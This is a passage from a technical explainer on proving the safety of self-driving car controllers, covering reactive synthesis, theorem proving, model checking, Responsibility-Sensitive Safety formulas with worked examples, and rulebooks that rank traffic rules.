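Engineers can also have a program construct a controller from the specification, so that it is correct from the start. Computer scientists call this *reactive synthesis*, because the controller has to react to surroundings it doesn't control. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments*, by Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli, applies it to the road-driving rules of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless vehicles. The car has to reach its next checkpoint, stay about a metre clear of everything, obey speed limits, take its turn at junctions and turn left only into a large enough gap. If something blocks its lane, it has to stop completely and check for oncoming traffic before pulling out.

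No car can guarantee all this unconditionally, since another driver can always ram it. The specification therefore has the form

(the environment keeps its assumptions) → (the car keeps its rules)

The synthesis program treats driving as a two-player game between the ego vehicle and its environment, which is everything the vehicle doesn't control. The environment moves, for example by sending an oncoming car, and the ego vehicle responds. The program searches for a *winning strategy*, one that obeys the rules whatever the environment does within the assumptions made about it. If it finds one, it returns an automaton, which is in effect a table listing the next move for each situation. If none exists, it returns the starting positions from which the environment can force a violation while staying within those assumptions.

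The double-parked van makes a small example:

```
left lane     [     ]  [  B  ]  [  F  ]   <- oncoming cars
right lane    [  A  ]  [ van ]  [  C  ]
```

The ego vehicle starts in A, and its route to C passes through B. In each turn it can stay or advance one cell. Oncoming cars enter at F, and in each turn they wait or move one cell to the left. They move first, and the ego vehicle sees their move before it chooses its own. It must never share a cell with another car, and it must eventually reach C.

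The program starts from the collision, in which the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are both in B, and works backwards to find positions from which the environment can force it. If the ego vehicle is in B and an oncoming car is in F, that car can drive into B before the ego vehicle moves, so this position is also unsafe. Every other position is safe, because the ego vehicle can always wait in A, and from B with F empty it can go on to C before an oncoming car reaches B. The safe strategy is to wait in A until B and F are both empty, then go.

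This strategy never causes a collision, but it doesn't guarantee arrival, because the environment can send an endless stream of cars and keep the ego vehicle waiting in A forever. The program would report that no winning strategy exists. If the engineers add the assumption that B and F are both empty infinitely often, the same strategy wins. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues had to make nearly the same assumption about their oncoming lane.

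The limit of one cell per turn matters just as much. If an oncoming car could cover two cells in a turn, it could appear in B from beyond F just after the ego vehicle pulled out, and the only safe strategy would be never to pass the van.

### From twelve states to trillions

This small road has 12 states, because the ego vehicle has three possible positions and B and F can each be empty or occupied. Each additional cell that may hold a car doubles the number of states, so a road with 40 such cells has more than three trillion. In general, N variables with M possible values each can produce an automaton with up to M^N states.

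Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite a result that programs can solve these games in polynomial time for a class of specifications called Generalized Reactivity(1), which combine conditions that hold at every step with conditions that hold infinitely often. However, the time is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The researchers kept the problem manageable by planning only two cells ahead and solving a new game as the car advanced. Their software first checked that two cells were enough and that every short game had a winning strategy. For a simulated network of a few roads, each two cells wide, the resulting automata had 571 to 2,434 states and each took 0.7 to 6.5 seconds to compute on a laptop of the time.

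Someone must first divide the continuous road into cells. Each basic statement in the specification, such as "the car is in the right lane", must be either true throughout a cell or false throughout it. The program may include a move between two cells only if a low-level controller can make the car perform it. In their example, the researchers met this condition by modeling a vehicle that can immediately move in any direction, including sideways, with small disturbances. A real car cannot move this way, so it would need a more complicated model and a new proof.

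They also mention a way to build the states that takes less computation, using random trees like those in nuTonomy's planner. At the time, this method guaranteed correctness only for the environment as it was at that moment, so nuTonomy's taxis would not automatically have had the guarantee that the two-player game provides.

The researchers needed eleven assumptions to give the car a winning strategy. At the start, the car touches nothing, and if it is in the left lane, there is an obstacle in the right one. The road is never completely blocked. The car detects every obstacle and vehicle before it comes within one cell of it. Other vehicles stay in their lanes and don't hit obstacles. They don't hit the car from behind while it moves forward, and they don't hit it when it stops. Traffic keeps moving, and gaps keep appearing at the junction and in the oncoming lane.

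The taxis that cut across lanes around nuTonomy's car in Singapore broke one of these assumptions. Once an assumption is broken, the specification requires nothing of the car. The controller may still respond sensibly, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

### Proving that a car can always stop in time

A grid works well for lanes and turns, but braking is continuous, and a grid can miss a collision that happens between two time steps. *Theorem proving* handles continuous motion. Engineers describe the controller and the laws of motion in one formal language and prove that no crash can follow, while a computer checks every step of the proof. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite an early example, *Adaptive Cruise Control: Hybrid, Distributed, and Now Formally Verified* (2011), in which Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that cars under adaptive cruise control don't collide, however many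 are on the road. "Hybrid" means that the software makes decisions at separate moments while the cars move continuously.

The central idea is an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that no permitted action can make false. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

Here x and v are position and speed, f marks the follower, and l marks the leader. The follower can always brake at b or harder, and the leader never brakes harder than B, which is at least as large as b. Each side of the formula is the point where that car would stop, so the invariant means that the follower would stop behind the leader. The Munich group's safe-distance rule uses the same two braking distances.

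The proof then shows that the invariant prevents a crash. Suppose the follower, which starts behind, touches the leader. At first contact, it must be going at least as fast as the leader. Since its brakes can't be assumed to be stronger than the leader's, it needs at least as much road to stop. Its stopping point therefore can't be behind the leader's, which contradicts the invariant.

It remains to show that the controller preserves the invariant. When a car accelerates at a, its stopping point moves forward at a rate of v(1 + a/b). If the follower brakes at b, then a = −b and the stopping point stands still, and if it brakes harder, the point moves back. The leader's stopping point never moves back, because the leader never exceeds B. Braking is therefore always safe. Accelerating is safe only if there is room for the follower's stopping point to advance until the controller next decides.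 If that takes at most t seconds and the car accelerates at no more than A, the extra room is

(1 + A/b)(v_f·t + A·t²/2)

The controller may accelerate if the gap includes this margin, and must brake otherwise.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s). The follower can brake at b = 6 m/s² and the leader at B = 9 m/s², so the follower needs 52.1 metres to stop and the leader 34.7, a difference of 17.4 metres. If the follower can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² and its controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, the margin for travel before the next decision adds 3.3 metres. The follower may therefore accelerate only if the gap is more than about 20.7 metres.

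The argument uses symbols instead of sampled values, so it holds for every speed and gap, which no test drive could show. But a person usually has to find the invariant and guide the proof. A proof about following in a lane also doesn't cover the van example, where the car has to steer round an obstacle and face oncoming traffic.

### Searching every short future on a grid

*Model checking* automates more of the work by searching through a system's possible states. In a recent example, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, designed a logic for motorway driving on a grid. It adds two kinds of operator to temporal logic. Spatial operators such as "front" and "left" refer to neighbouring cells, and naming operators can jump to a particular car or store its present position for later. For example, a formula can store the ego vehicle's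 cell, move to the next time step and require that the vehicle is now one cell further on. (The "hybrid" in the name refers to these naming operators, not to the mix of software and continuous motion.)

Their programs take a grid, a formula and a maximum number of steps, and return the sequences of positions, called *traces*, that satisfy the formula. An engineer can search for traces in which two cars share a cell. If the search finishes without finding one, no such collision can happen on that grid within that number of steps under the stated assumptions.

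The simplest of the three programs generates every possible trace, and the number of traces grows very quickly. A scenario in which the ego vehicle avoids a road hazard with another car nearby has 256 possible states and nearly 17 million traces of up to three steps, even on a two-by-two grid. The fastest program generates fewer traces by making assumptions about motion. On a grid of 15 cells, a car that can only stay put or move one cell forward has at most two possible next positions instead of 15, and the reduction multiplies with every step.

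In tests with a ten-minute limit, the simplest program timed out on the larger problems. Tulcan and colleagues intend the method for offline work such as generating test cases, since a car's control loop commonly runs ten times a second. The method doesn't prove that any particular controller is safe. The researchers suggest that engineers could combine it with a logic for continuous motion to verify that a controller safely carries out a plan made on the grid.

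### What a proof covers and what voids it

A proof about a controller shows that the formula holds in every run of the model that meets the assumptions. That includes runs nobody has tried or imagined, which is its advantage over counting miles driven. But the proof is about a model of the car and road, while a crash record comes from real driving and so includes the effects of bad maps, sensors that miss things, and failing parts.

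Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate *nominal safety* (whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works) from *functional safety* (whether hardware faults or software bugs cause danger). The proofs described here address nominal safety. They assume that the code running in the car matches the controller in the proof, that it finishes its calculations on time, and that the car carries out its commands.

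In the specification by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the map stores a value for each lane, which is 1 if the lane ends at a stop line and 0 if it doesn't. If the city adds a stop line and nobody updates the map, the value stays at 0. The controller can then cross the line without stopping and still satisfy the formula, because the formula refers to the stored value.

**A missed pedestrian.** The same specification assumes that the car knows the positions of all obstacles and vehicles accurately, so, like nuTonomy's top rule, it can't protect someone the sensors miss. Better sensors wouldn't fully solve this, because a person who steps out from behind the van may already be within one cell of the car when they first become visible. The model also includes only static obstacles and vehicles, so it doesn't cover a person walking across the road.

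The cruise-control example assumed that the follower could brake at b = 6 m/s². Suppose wear or a wet road reduces this to 5 m/s². The follower now needs 62.5 metres to stop from 90 km/h. If it is 21 metres behind when the leader brakes as hard as it can, it has only 55.7 metres in which to stop, so it crashes even though the controller did what the proof required. Engineers can guard against this by assuming weaker brakes, but the car must then always leave longer gaps.

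Even if every assumption holds, the car may drive badly because its specification is wrong. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues want their car to wait at a stop line if a vehicle with right of way is approaching or if another vehicle reached its own stop line first. As printed, however, their formula joins the two conditions with "and", so the car must wait only when both are true. With nobody at the other stop lines, a controller built from that formula could pull out in front of approaching traffic, as long as it kept a metre away. The synthesis program would not detect the mistake, because it checks only whether a controller can satisfy the formula, and the mistake makes the formula easier to satisfy.

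## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: proving that a car will not cause a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. They show that absolute safety is impossible in traffic with the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway. The car often has vehicles in front, behind and on both sides, and if one of their drivers swerves into it, it may have no way to escape. A self-driving car could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

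Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has a more modest aim, which is that the ego vehicle must never cause a crash and must drive carefully enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. RSS turns many of the assumptions that reactive synthesis makes about other drivers into duties, and whoever neglects a duty is responsible for any resulting crash.

RSS is Mobileye's interpretation of the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Mobileye wanted it to agree with ordinary judgements about fault without making the car so timid that it blocks traffic. It also wanted to prove that a car complies. Such a proof would be hopeless if an action that looks harmless now could lead, much later, to an unavoidable crash that is the ego vehicle's fault. RSS therefore defines its duties so that a car that has complied up to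 now always has a compliant next move.

### Five rules and two distances

RSS formalises five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

Under the third rule, for example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

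RSS makes its rules exact by defining a safe distance along the road and another sideways. Two cars are in a *dangerous situation* when they are too close in both directions. Being too close in only one direction is not dangerous, since cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, and cars in the same lane are always one behind the other.

The *proper response* is what each car must then do, and it depends on which distance became too short last. If the ego vehicle has closed in on the car ahead, it must brake. If two cars were already side by side and have drifted too close, both must stop moving towards each other.

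### The safe following distance, term by term

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car in a single lane, and neither ever reverses. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the lead car brakes as hard as it can just as the ego vehicle is speeding up. The ego vehicle keeps accelerating until its software reacts, and then brakes only as hard as its duty demands. The safe distance is the gap that both cars use up exactly by the time they have stopped:

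d = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, ρ is its response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is the minimum braking it must then apply. The lead car travels at speed w and never brakes harder than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the terms are:

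| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| v·ρ | distance the ego vehicle covers before it reacts, at its present speed | 10.0 |
| a·ρ²/2 | extra distance because it is accelerating | 0.3 |
| (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) | its braking distance, from the 21 m/s it has reached | 55.1 |
| −w²/(2B) | the lead car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 |
| d | safe distance | 40.4 |

That is about a two-second gap. If the ego vehicle is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 36.8 metres and the safe distance to 22 metres. If the lead car might stop at once, for example by hitting something, there is no lead-car braking distance to subtract, and the safe distance rises to about 65 metres.

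The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, although they could in principle collide earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that b is smaller than B. In the worst case, once the two cars have the same speed, the lead car slows faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the beginning or at the end.

The formula, when multiplied out, is identical to the condition for accelerating in the 2011 cruise-control proof, with the response time in place of the time between the controller's decisions. The physics was therefore not new, but RSS adds a definition of fault, along with duties that cover junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users as well as following another vehicle.

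### The proof by induction

When the gap becomes too short, the proper response allows the ego vehicle to accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped while the situation is still dangerous.

The proof divides the drive into stretches of time. It shows that each stretch has no rear-end collisions and ends in a situation that isn't dangerous, so the next can begin.

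The first stretch lasts until the ego vehicle starts moving. The vehicle has not hit anyone from behind, because it hasn't moved, and it may start moving only if the gap is safe.

Every later stretch begins with a safe gap. If the gap stays safe forever, there is no collision, since a gap has to become too short before it can reach zero. Otherwise, at the first moment the gap becomes too short, it still equals the safe distance, which by definition is enough for the ego vehicle to respond and stop without touching the lead car. Either the gap then becomes safe again, which ends the stretch, or the ego vehicle stops, and the stretch ends when the vehicle next sets off, again with a safe gap. The same argument applies to the next stretch, and so on for as long as the car drives.

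The argument's only assumption about the lead car is that it won't reverse or brake harder than B. A similar induction covers sideways movements and shows that if every road user responded properly, there would be no collisions, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

### Why the strictest constraint is enough

The ego vehicle has duties to many road users at once, and RSS calculates them for one road user at a time. Each proper response sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration. If the proper response to the car ahead is to brake at 4 m/s² or harder, and the proper response to a car merging from the right is only to avoid speeding up, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. The planner can take the lowest limit, and the calculation grows in proportion to the number of road users, not exponentially as in the synthesis games.

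This works only because no other duty conflicts with the duty to brake. If RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, the ego vehicle might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front, and the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together. The ego vehicle's one duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than B, which is compatible with its duty to brake at b because b is smaller.

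Under the fifth rule, if another driver fails to respond properly, the ego vehicle must look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving, assuming the other driver carries on as before. It may use the manoeuvre only if it still meets its duties to everyone else, so that avoiding one crash doesn't cause another.

### People and cars out of sight

The fourth rule is harder to make exact. If the ego vehicle had to assume that every hidden spot might conceal a car moving at any speed, it could never pull out past a building at a junction. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden vehicles stay below a speed that depends on the road and on who has priority.

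It makes a similar concession for pedestrians. Next to the double-parked van, the ego vehicle may assume that nobody will dash out from behind it faster than a set limit. If somebody does and the car hits them, the car has complied with RSS and is not responsible. The proof uses RSS's definition of fault, and people outside the company may judge fault differently.

Under RSS, nobody is responsible in one case. The ego vehicle follows another car on a motorway, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a third one that has stopped. The ego vehicle can't swerve because there is a car beside it, and it hits the stopped car. The ego vehicle was entitled to assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. That driver wasn't, but wasn't in the collision. Without this assumption, the ego vehicle would have to follow every car as if a stationary one were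 hidden in front of it. At 30 m/s that requires a gap of 45 metres even with braking at 10 m/s², and human drivers commonly leave less.

The arithmetic for pedestrians also needs checking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car should stay out of the path of someone running at 10 km/h unless it is at least 15 metres ahead of them. But the values they give, a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², produce a distance of about 5 metres.

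### Soundness, usefulness and who sets the numbers

The proof depends on values that somebody has to choose. A high B makes the model more *sound*, because the assumption about the lead car will almost never fail, but less *useful*, because the ego vehicle must leave longer gaps. If B is infinite, the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still.

Published parameter values vary widely. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) set the ego car's braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance would roughly match the German rule of thumb, which is half the speedometer reading in metres. With its other values (a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s²), the formula gives 48 metres at 100 km/h, while the Munich group's very similar formula gave about 10 metres. The 2024 values also require more than a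 metre of sideways clearance between two cars driving straight, in case they start to drift together.

In the highD motorway recordings, which both groups used, many drivers didn't keep even the Munich group's distance, so presumably fewer would keep one several times as long. A self-driving car that kept the longer distance would leave gaps that other drivers could repeatedly move into.

However, a gap shorter than the RSS distance isn't necessarily a near miss. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) counts a recorded lane change as risky only if the gap stays below the RSS distance for a long time, and describes examples in which it was too short for just the first two seconds. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, looks for situations that a car could survive but the planner under test does not. The RSS distances are too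 cautious to mark the limit of what a car could survive, so it replaces them with shorter ones based on what is physically possible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameter values, because these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about other drivers. They allow the values to differ between robots and people, and for wet or icy roads. If manufacturers chose the values, each could decide how much risk to leave out of its own proof.

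Standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE (2022) lists, for a set of traffic scenarios, the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about other road users' foreseeable behaviour. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the problem with the question of whether a driver would really expect a pedestrian on the pavement to leap into the road at any moment.

The standard doesn't set parameter values, so a developer can follow it and choose its own wherever no regulator has fixed them. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives methods for finding suitable values, and a 2025 amendment adds scenarios and kinds of road user. IEEE's working group excludes perception errors from the standard and warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The industry also played a large part in writing the standard. According to *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*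 (2020), the group's chair then came from Intel, Mobileye's parent company, its vice chair from Waymo and its secretary from Uber. RSS and the rulebooks were both among the contributions.

### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

Even an agreed value may be wrong for a particular stretch of road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined how real brakes and weather affect RSS. Weast worked for Intel, which also funded the research, so the criticism came partly from RSS's supporters. At the time, Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet of fully automated cars.

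A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road. The grip depends on the road surface and on how firmly the car presses down on it. On a downhill slope, the car presses less firmly, and gravity also pulls it forward. If the coefficient of friction is 0.1, which is typical of ice, a car on a 10% downhill slope can't slow down at all. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, so less is left for braking. Brakes also weaken when they overheat or get wet.

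The lead car, by contrast, may brake harder than B because it has better tyres or upgraded brakes. The two cars can also have different grip at the same moment. In snow, for example, the lead car may brake on a cleared strip while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 90 km/h with a response time of half a second. If the lead car brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the self-driving car behind it brakes at no less than 0.6 g, the safe distance is about 40 metres. It rises to 100 metres if the self-driving car can be sure of only 0.3 g, and to 695 metres on ice, at 0.05 g. The safety proof holds on ice only if the car allows for such weak braking, but keeping a 695-metre gap on dry roads would be intolerable.

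Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula doesn't cover, and they supply a corrected version. If the ego vehicle has better brakes than the lead car, the two can collide while braking even though the ego vehicle's stopping point is behind the lead car's. Suppose two cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, but the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at no more than 4 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the ego vehicle gains 0.75 metres on the lead car before it reacts, and another 1.1 metres before its stronger brakes slow it to the lead car's speed, so it needs a gap of nearly 2 metres. The original proof still holds because it assumed that the lead car brakes harder, but software that used the formula outside that assumption would be wrong.

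There is no such simple correction for variable grip. The proposed solution is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, called *micro operational design domains*. One might cover flat, dry motorways and another steep hills with patches of ice. Engineers prove safety separately for the worst case in each set, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. It can also switch in advance, for example by slowing down before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing.

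The paper acknowledges that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around". In practice, it lets the car stop leaving gaps long enough for ice when the road is dry. But the proof now holds only if the car has picked the right set of conditions, which depends on sensors, maps and weather data. The probability of picking wrongly has to be estimated from statistics, and RSS was supposed to reduce the need for statistical evidence.

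Other researchers estimate the values directly. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a learned model that estimates the lead car's grip. The dangerous error is to underestimate the grip, because the ego vehicle then overestimates the lead car's stopping distance and follows too closely. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other vehicles will move, infers limits on acceleration and braking from their past trajectories instead of fixing them in advance. This makes the predictions less cautious and more realistic. The inferred limits are a weak basis for a proof, though, because a driver who has only braked gently so far can still brake hard.

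To handle sensor errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed sensor systems that work independently, so that a dangerous mistake requires at least two of them to fail together. They claimed that engineers could then validate the sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. This reduction depends on the failures being independent, but heavy snow, for example, could affect several sensors at once.

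### When the response time changes

The response time can also vary. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies cars that send some of their computing, such as trajectory planning, to a remote server. This saves energy and computing power on board, but the wireless connection adds delay.

In the earlier example, raising the response time from 0.5 to 1 second raises the safe distance from 40 to about 56 metres. A car with 50 metres of room would be safe if it planned on board but not if it relied on a remote server. Dehler and colleagues call such a situation *guarded*. The car may keep using the server, but it starts its own planner and prepares to brake. If the gap shrinks until there is only just time to switch over and respond, the car takes back control and brakes. They tested this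 in simulation and on a real car, and reported better safety than with earlier ways of dividing the computing between car and server. The drawback is that the car can use the server less often.

### Proving that the car also gets there

A car that stays parked causes no crashes, so it satisfies plain RSS. This matters most when stopping in place would be a bad outcome. Suppose a car on a motorway has to pull over onto the hard shoulder, two lanes to the right, with other vehicles in between. If it brakes whenever a gap becomes too short, it may avoid every collision but still drive past the place where it should have stopped.

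*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) extends RSS to prove that the car completes such a manoeuvre as well as avoiding collisions. The work comes from a group around Ichiro Hasuo at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. It uses a form of Hoare logic, a standard method for proving things about programs, with differential equations added to describe the cars' motion. Each statement has the form

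{A} α {B} : S

which means that if condition A holds when the car begins control strategy α, then α will finish, B will hold at the end, and S will hold throughout. For pulling over, B is "the car has stopped at the right place on the shoulder" and S is "the car keeps its RSS distance from all the others". The engineers have to find A and α.

The engineers divide the manoeuvre into steps and work backwards, making the condition for each step the goal of the step before it, until they reach a condition the car can check at the outset. Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 3 seconds to change lanes. It needs 50 metres to stop, so it must reach the shoulder at least 50 metres before the target. Each lane change covers 60 metres, so it must begin the last one at least 110 metres away and the one before that at least 170 metres away, each time with a safe gap to move into.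 The engineers work out separate conditions for merging in front of a vehicle in the next lane and for merging behind it. The car can complete the manoeuvre if the condition for at least one option holds.

*Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023) presents two simulations. In the first, a car without RSS cut in dangerously, and a car with plain RSS never reached the shoulder. With the goal-aware rule, the car braked, merged behind the other vehicle and stopped where it should. In the second, all three versions arrived safely, but the goal-aware car was faster because its proof showed that it could accelerate and merge in front. These simulations show that a proof can justify bolder driving as well as more caution, but two chosen examples can't show how often the method helps.

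The stronger guarantee requires stronger assumptions about other drivers. For the pull-over case, *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) assumes that all other vehicles stay in their lanes and keep a constant speed within known limits, unless they get too close to the vehicle ahead and have to brake until the gap is safe again. Plain RSS, by contrast, allows for a lead car braking hard at any moment. Under the goal-aware rule, a driver who speeds up to close the gap breaks the assumptions, and the self-driving car may then fail to reach the shoulder even if it follows the rule.

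The group has also had to prove each kind of situation separately, because engineers must derive an RSS rule for every driving scenario and prove that it is safe (*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, 2023). Software can check the steps, and Hasuo notes that checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one, so a regulator or an insurer could do it. A person still has to describe the scenario, divide it up and decide what the other drivers might do.

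## Ranking the rules: which one the car should break first

Mobileye designed the duties in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety not to conflict, but most traffic rules can. Suppose the car is behind the double-parked van again, and its specification has three rules: stay in the lane, keep half a metre from other vehicles, and don't stay stuck behind an obstacle. If the lane is too narrow to pass the van with that gap, every trajectory breaks at least one rule. A formula that joins the rules with "and" is then false for every trajectory, including one that hits the van, so it gives the planner no reason to avoid the collision.

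Robustness in signal temporal logic gives each trajectory a number, but for rules joined with "and" that number is the worst of the separate values. A car that passes 20 centimetres too close gets −0.2, and one that crosses the line by a metre gets −1, so passing too close ranks higher. It does so only because 0.2 is less than 1, although nobody has decided that the line matters more than the gap.

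### Rules as scores, rulebooks as rankings

Censi and colleagues replace true and false with scores and then rank the rules. They define a *rule* as any function that gives an outcome a number, zero or higher, for how badly it breaks the rule. The outcome includes everyone's movements, since a collision depends on both parties, but if the other road users' movements are fixed, the rule can be said to score the ego vehicle's trajectory. Passenger comfort and route length count as rules too, since a rule need not come from the law.

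A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a *preorder*, which is a ranking that can leave some pairs of rules uncompared. The ranking has to be consistent, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives three examples. Avoiding collisions outranks using the turn signals correctly; staying on the drivable surface and respecting the lane's direction rank equally; and the safety of property and the safety of animals are not ranked relative to each other.

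The ranking of rules determines a ranking of trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if

for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less than y does.

A trajectory may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues prove that the resulting order is also a preorder, so x can't be better than y, y better than z and z better than x. If every rule has its own place in the ranking, the result is the *lexicographic order*, in which two trajectories are compared on the top rule first and lower rules are used only to break ties, as in a dictionary.

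Every trajectory has a score on every rule, so no outcome counts as infeasible, and trajectories can be compared even when all of them are terrible. In any finite set of candidates, at least one is not beaten by any other. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) ranks its traffic rules but keeps the car's physical limits on braking and steering as hard constraints, because a planner gains nothing from a trajectory that the car can't drive.

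### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the method with an obstacle in the car's lane, much like the van. The car can stay blocked behind the obstacle (a), squeeze past inside the lane (b), cross the lane boundary to pass with more room (c), or do the same by a longer path (d). For simplicity, they give each rule except path length a score of 0 or 1.

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
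|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage: don't get stuck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping: don't cross the boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance: don't pass too close | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

Suppose the rulebook puts blockage at the top and path length at the bottom, with lane keeping and clearance in between but not ranked against each other. Then b, c and d are all better than a, because only a breaks the top rule. Trajectory c is better than d, because they differ only in length. But the rulebook doesn't rank b against c or d, because b is worse on clearance, c and d are worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them.

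Deciding whether lane keeping or clearance ranks higher settles both pairs. The order from best to worst is b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks higher, and c, d, b, a if clearance does. When Censi and colleagues gave the two complete rankings to the planner of nuTonomy's research car, the car stayed in its lane with lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary with clearance ranked higher.

The table also shows how an engineer could explain the car's choice afterwards. Under the clearance-first ranking, the car chose c over b because b passes too close, and the lower-ranked rules did not matter. Wongpiromsarn proves more generally that if a rejected trajectory does better than the chosen one on some rule, it must do worse on another rule that is not lower in priority. Engineers can name that rule. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) and other papers address the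 separate computing problem of finding the best of the countless trajectories a real car could drive.

### Filling the gaps without overturning earlier decisions

Censi and colleagues leave gaps in the ranking deliberately, following the maxim "good specifications specify little". Developers then fill them with three operations:

- *Priority refinement* ranks two rules that had no ranking, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
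- *Aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into a single score, for example a weighted sum.
- *Augmentation* adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that none of these operations reverses a decision. If x was strictly better than y before the change, it still is afterwards, but pairs that were undecided may now be decided. Wongpiromsarn (2026) adds in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that these operations can always be repeated until the ranking is complete, and that the best choice under the complete ranking is also a best choice under the original.

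The restriction on augmentation keeps a new rule from reversing earlier preferences. If somebody added "never cross a solid line" above blockage in the obstacle example, trajectory a would go from worse than c to better, and a car without room to pass inside its lane would wait behind the obstacle instead of crossing the line. A new rule at the bottom can't cause such a reversal because it only decides between trajectories that the other rules leave tied or undecided.

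This complicates a proposal by Censi and colleagues to write an "international rulebook" and add local rules for each region, such as which side of the road to drive on. Their theorem only allows new rules to be added at the lowest priority, but driving on the correct side should rank above a comfortable ride. The shared rulebook would therefore have to include "keep to the correct side" from the start and let each region specify which side that is.

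Aggregation uses weights only between rules of equal rank. In one of the nuTonomy experiments, a car had to change lanes before a junction while a stationary vehicle was in the way. The planner added two penalties, one for changing lanes close to the junction and one for turning sharply, with the second multiplied by a constant. The car took a different path when the constant was positive than when it was zero, because the constant determines how much extra turning the planner allows for an earlier lane change.

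Many driving benchmarks rely much more on weights. *DriveCritic* (2025) describes a common score that multiplies penalties for safety violations by a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. A hard safety violation sets the product to zero, so two crashes at very different speeds can get the same score. That is acceptable in a test that only has to fail the planner, but a car can't use the score to choose the less harmful crash.

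### How the choice of score changes the driving

Even with a fixed ranking, a car's behaviour depends on how engineers score each violation. Censi and colleagues give three possible ways to score violations of a 45 km/h speed limit. The table applies them to two invented drives that both break the limit.

| Score | 48 km/h for 10 s | 65 km/h for 4 s | Better drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the car ever exceeds 45, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | tie |
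| Seconds above 45 | 10 | 4 | 65 km/h |
| Seconds above 45 × greatest excess in km/h | 30 | 80 | 48 km/h |

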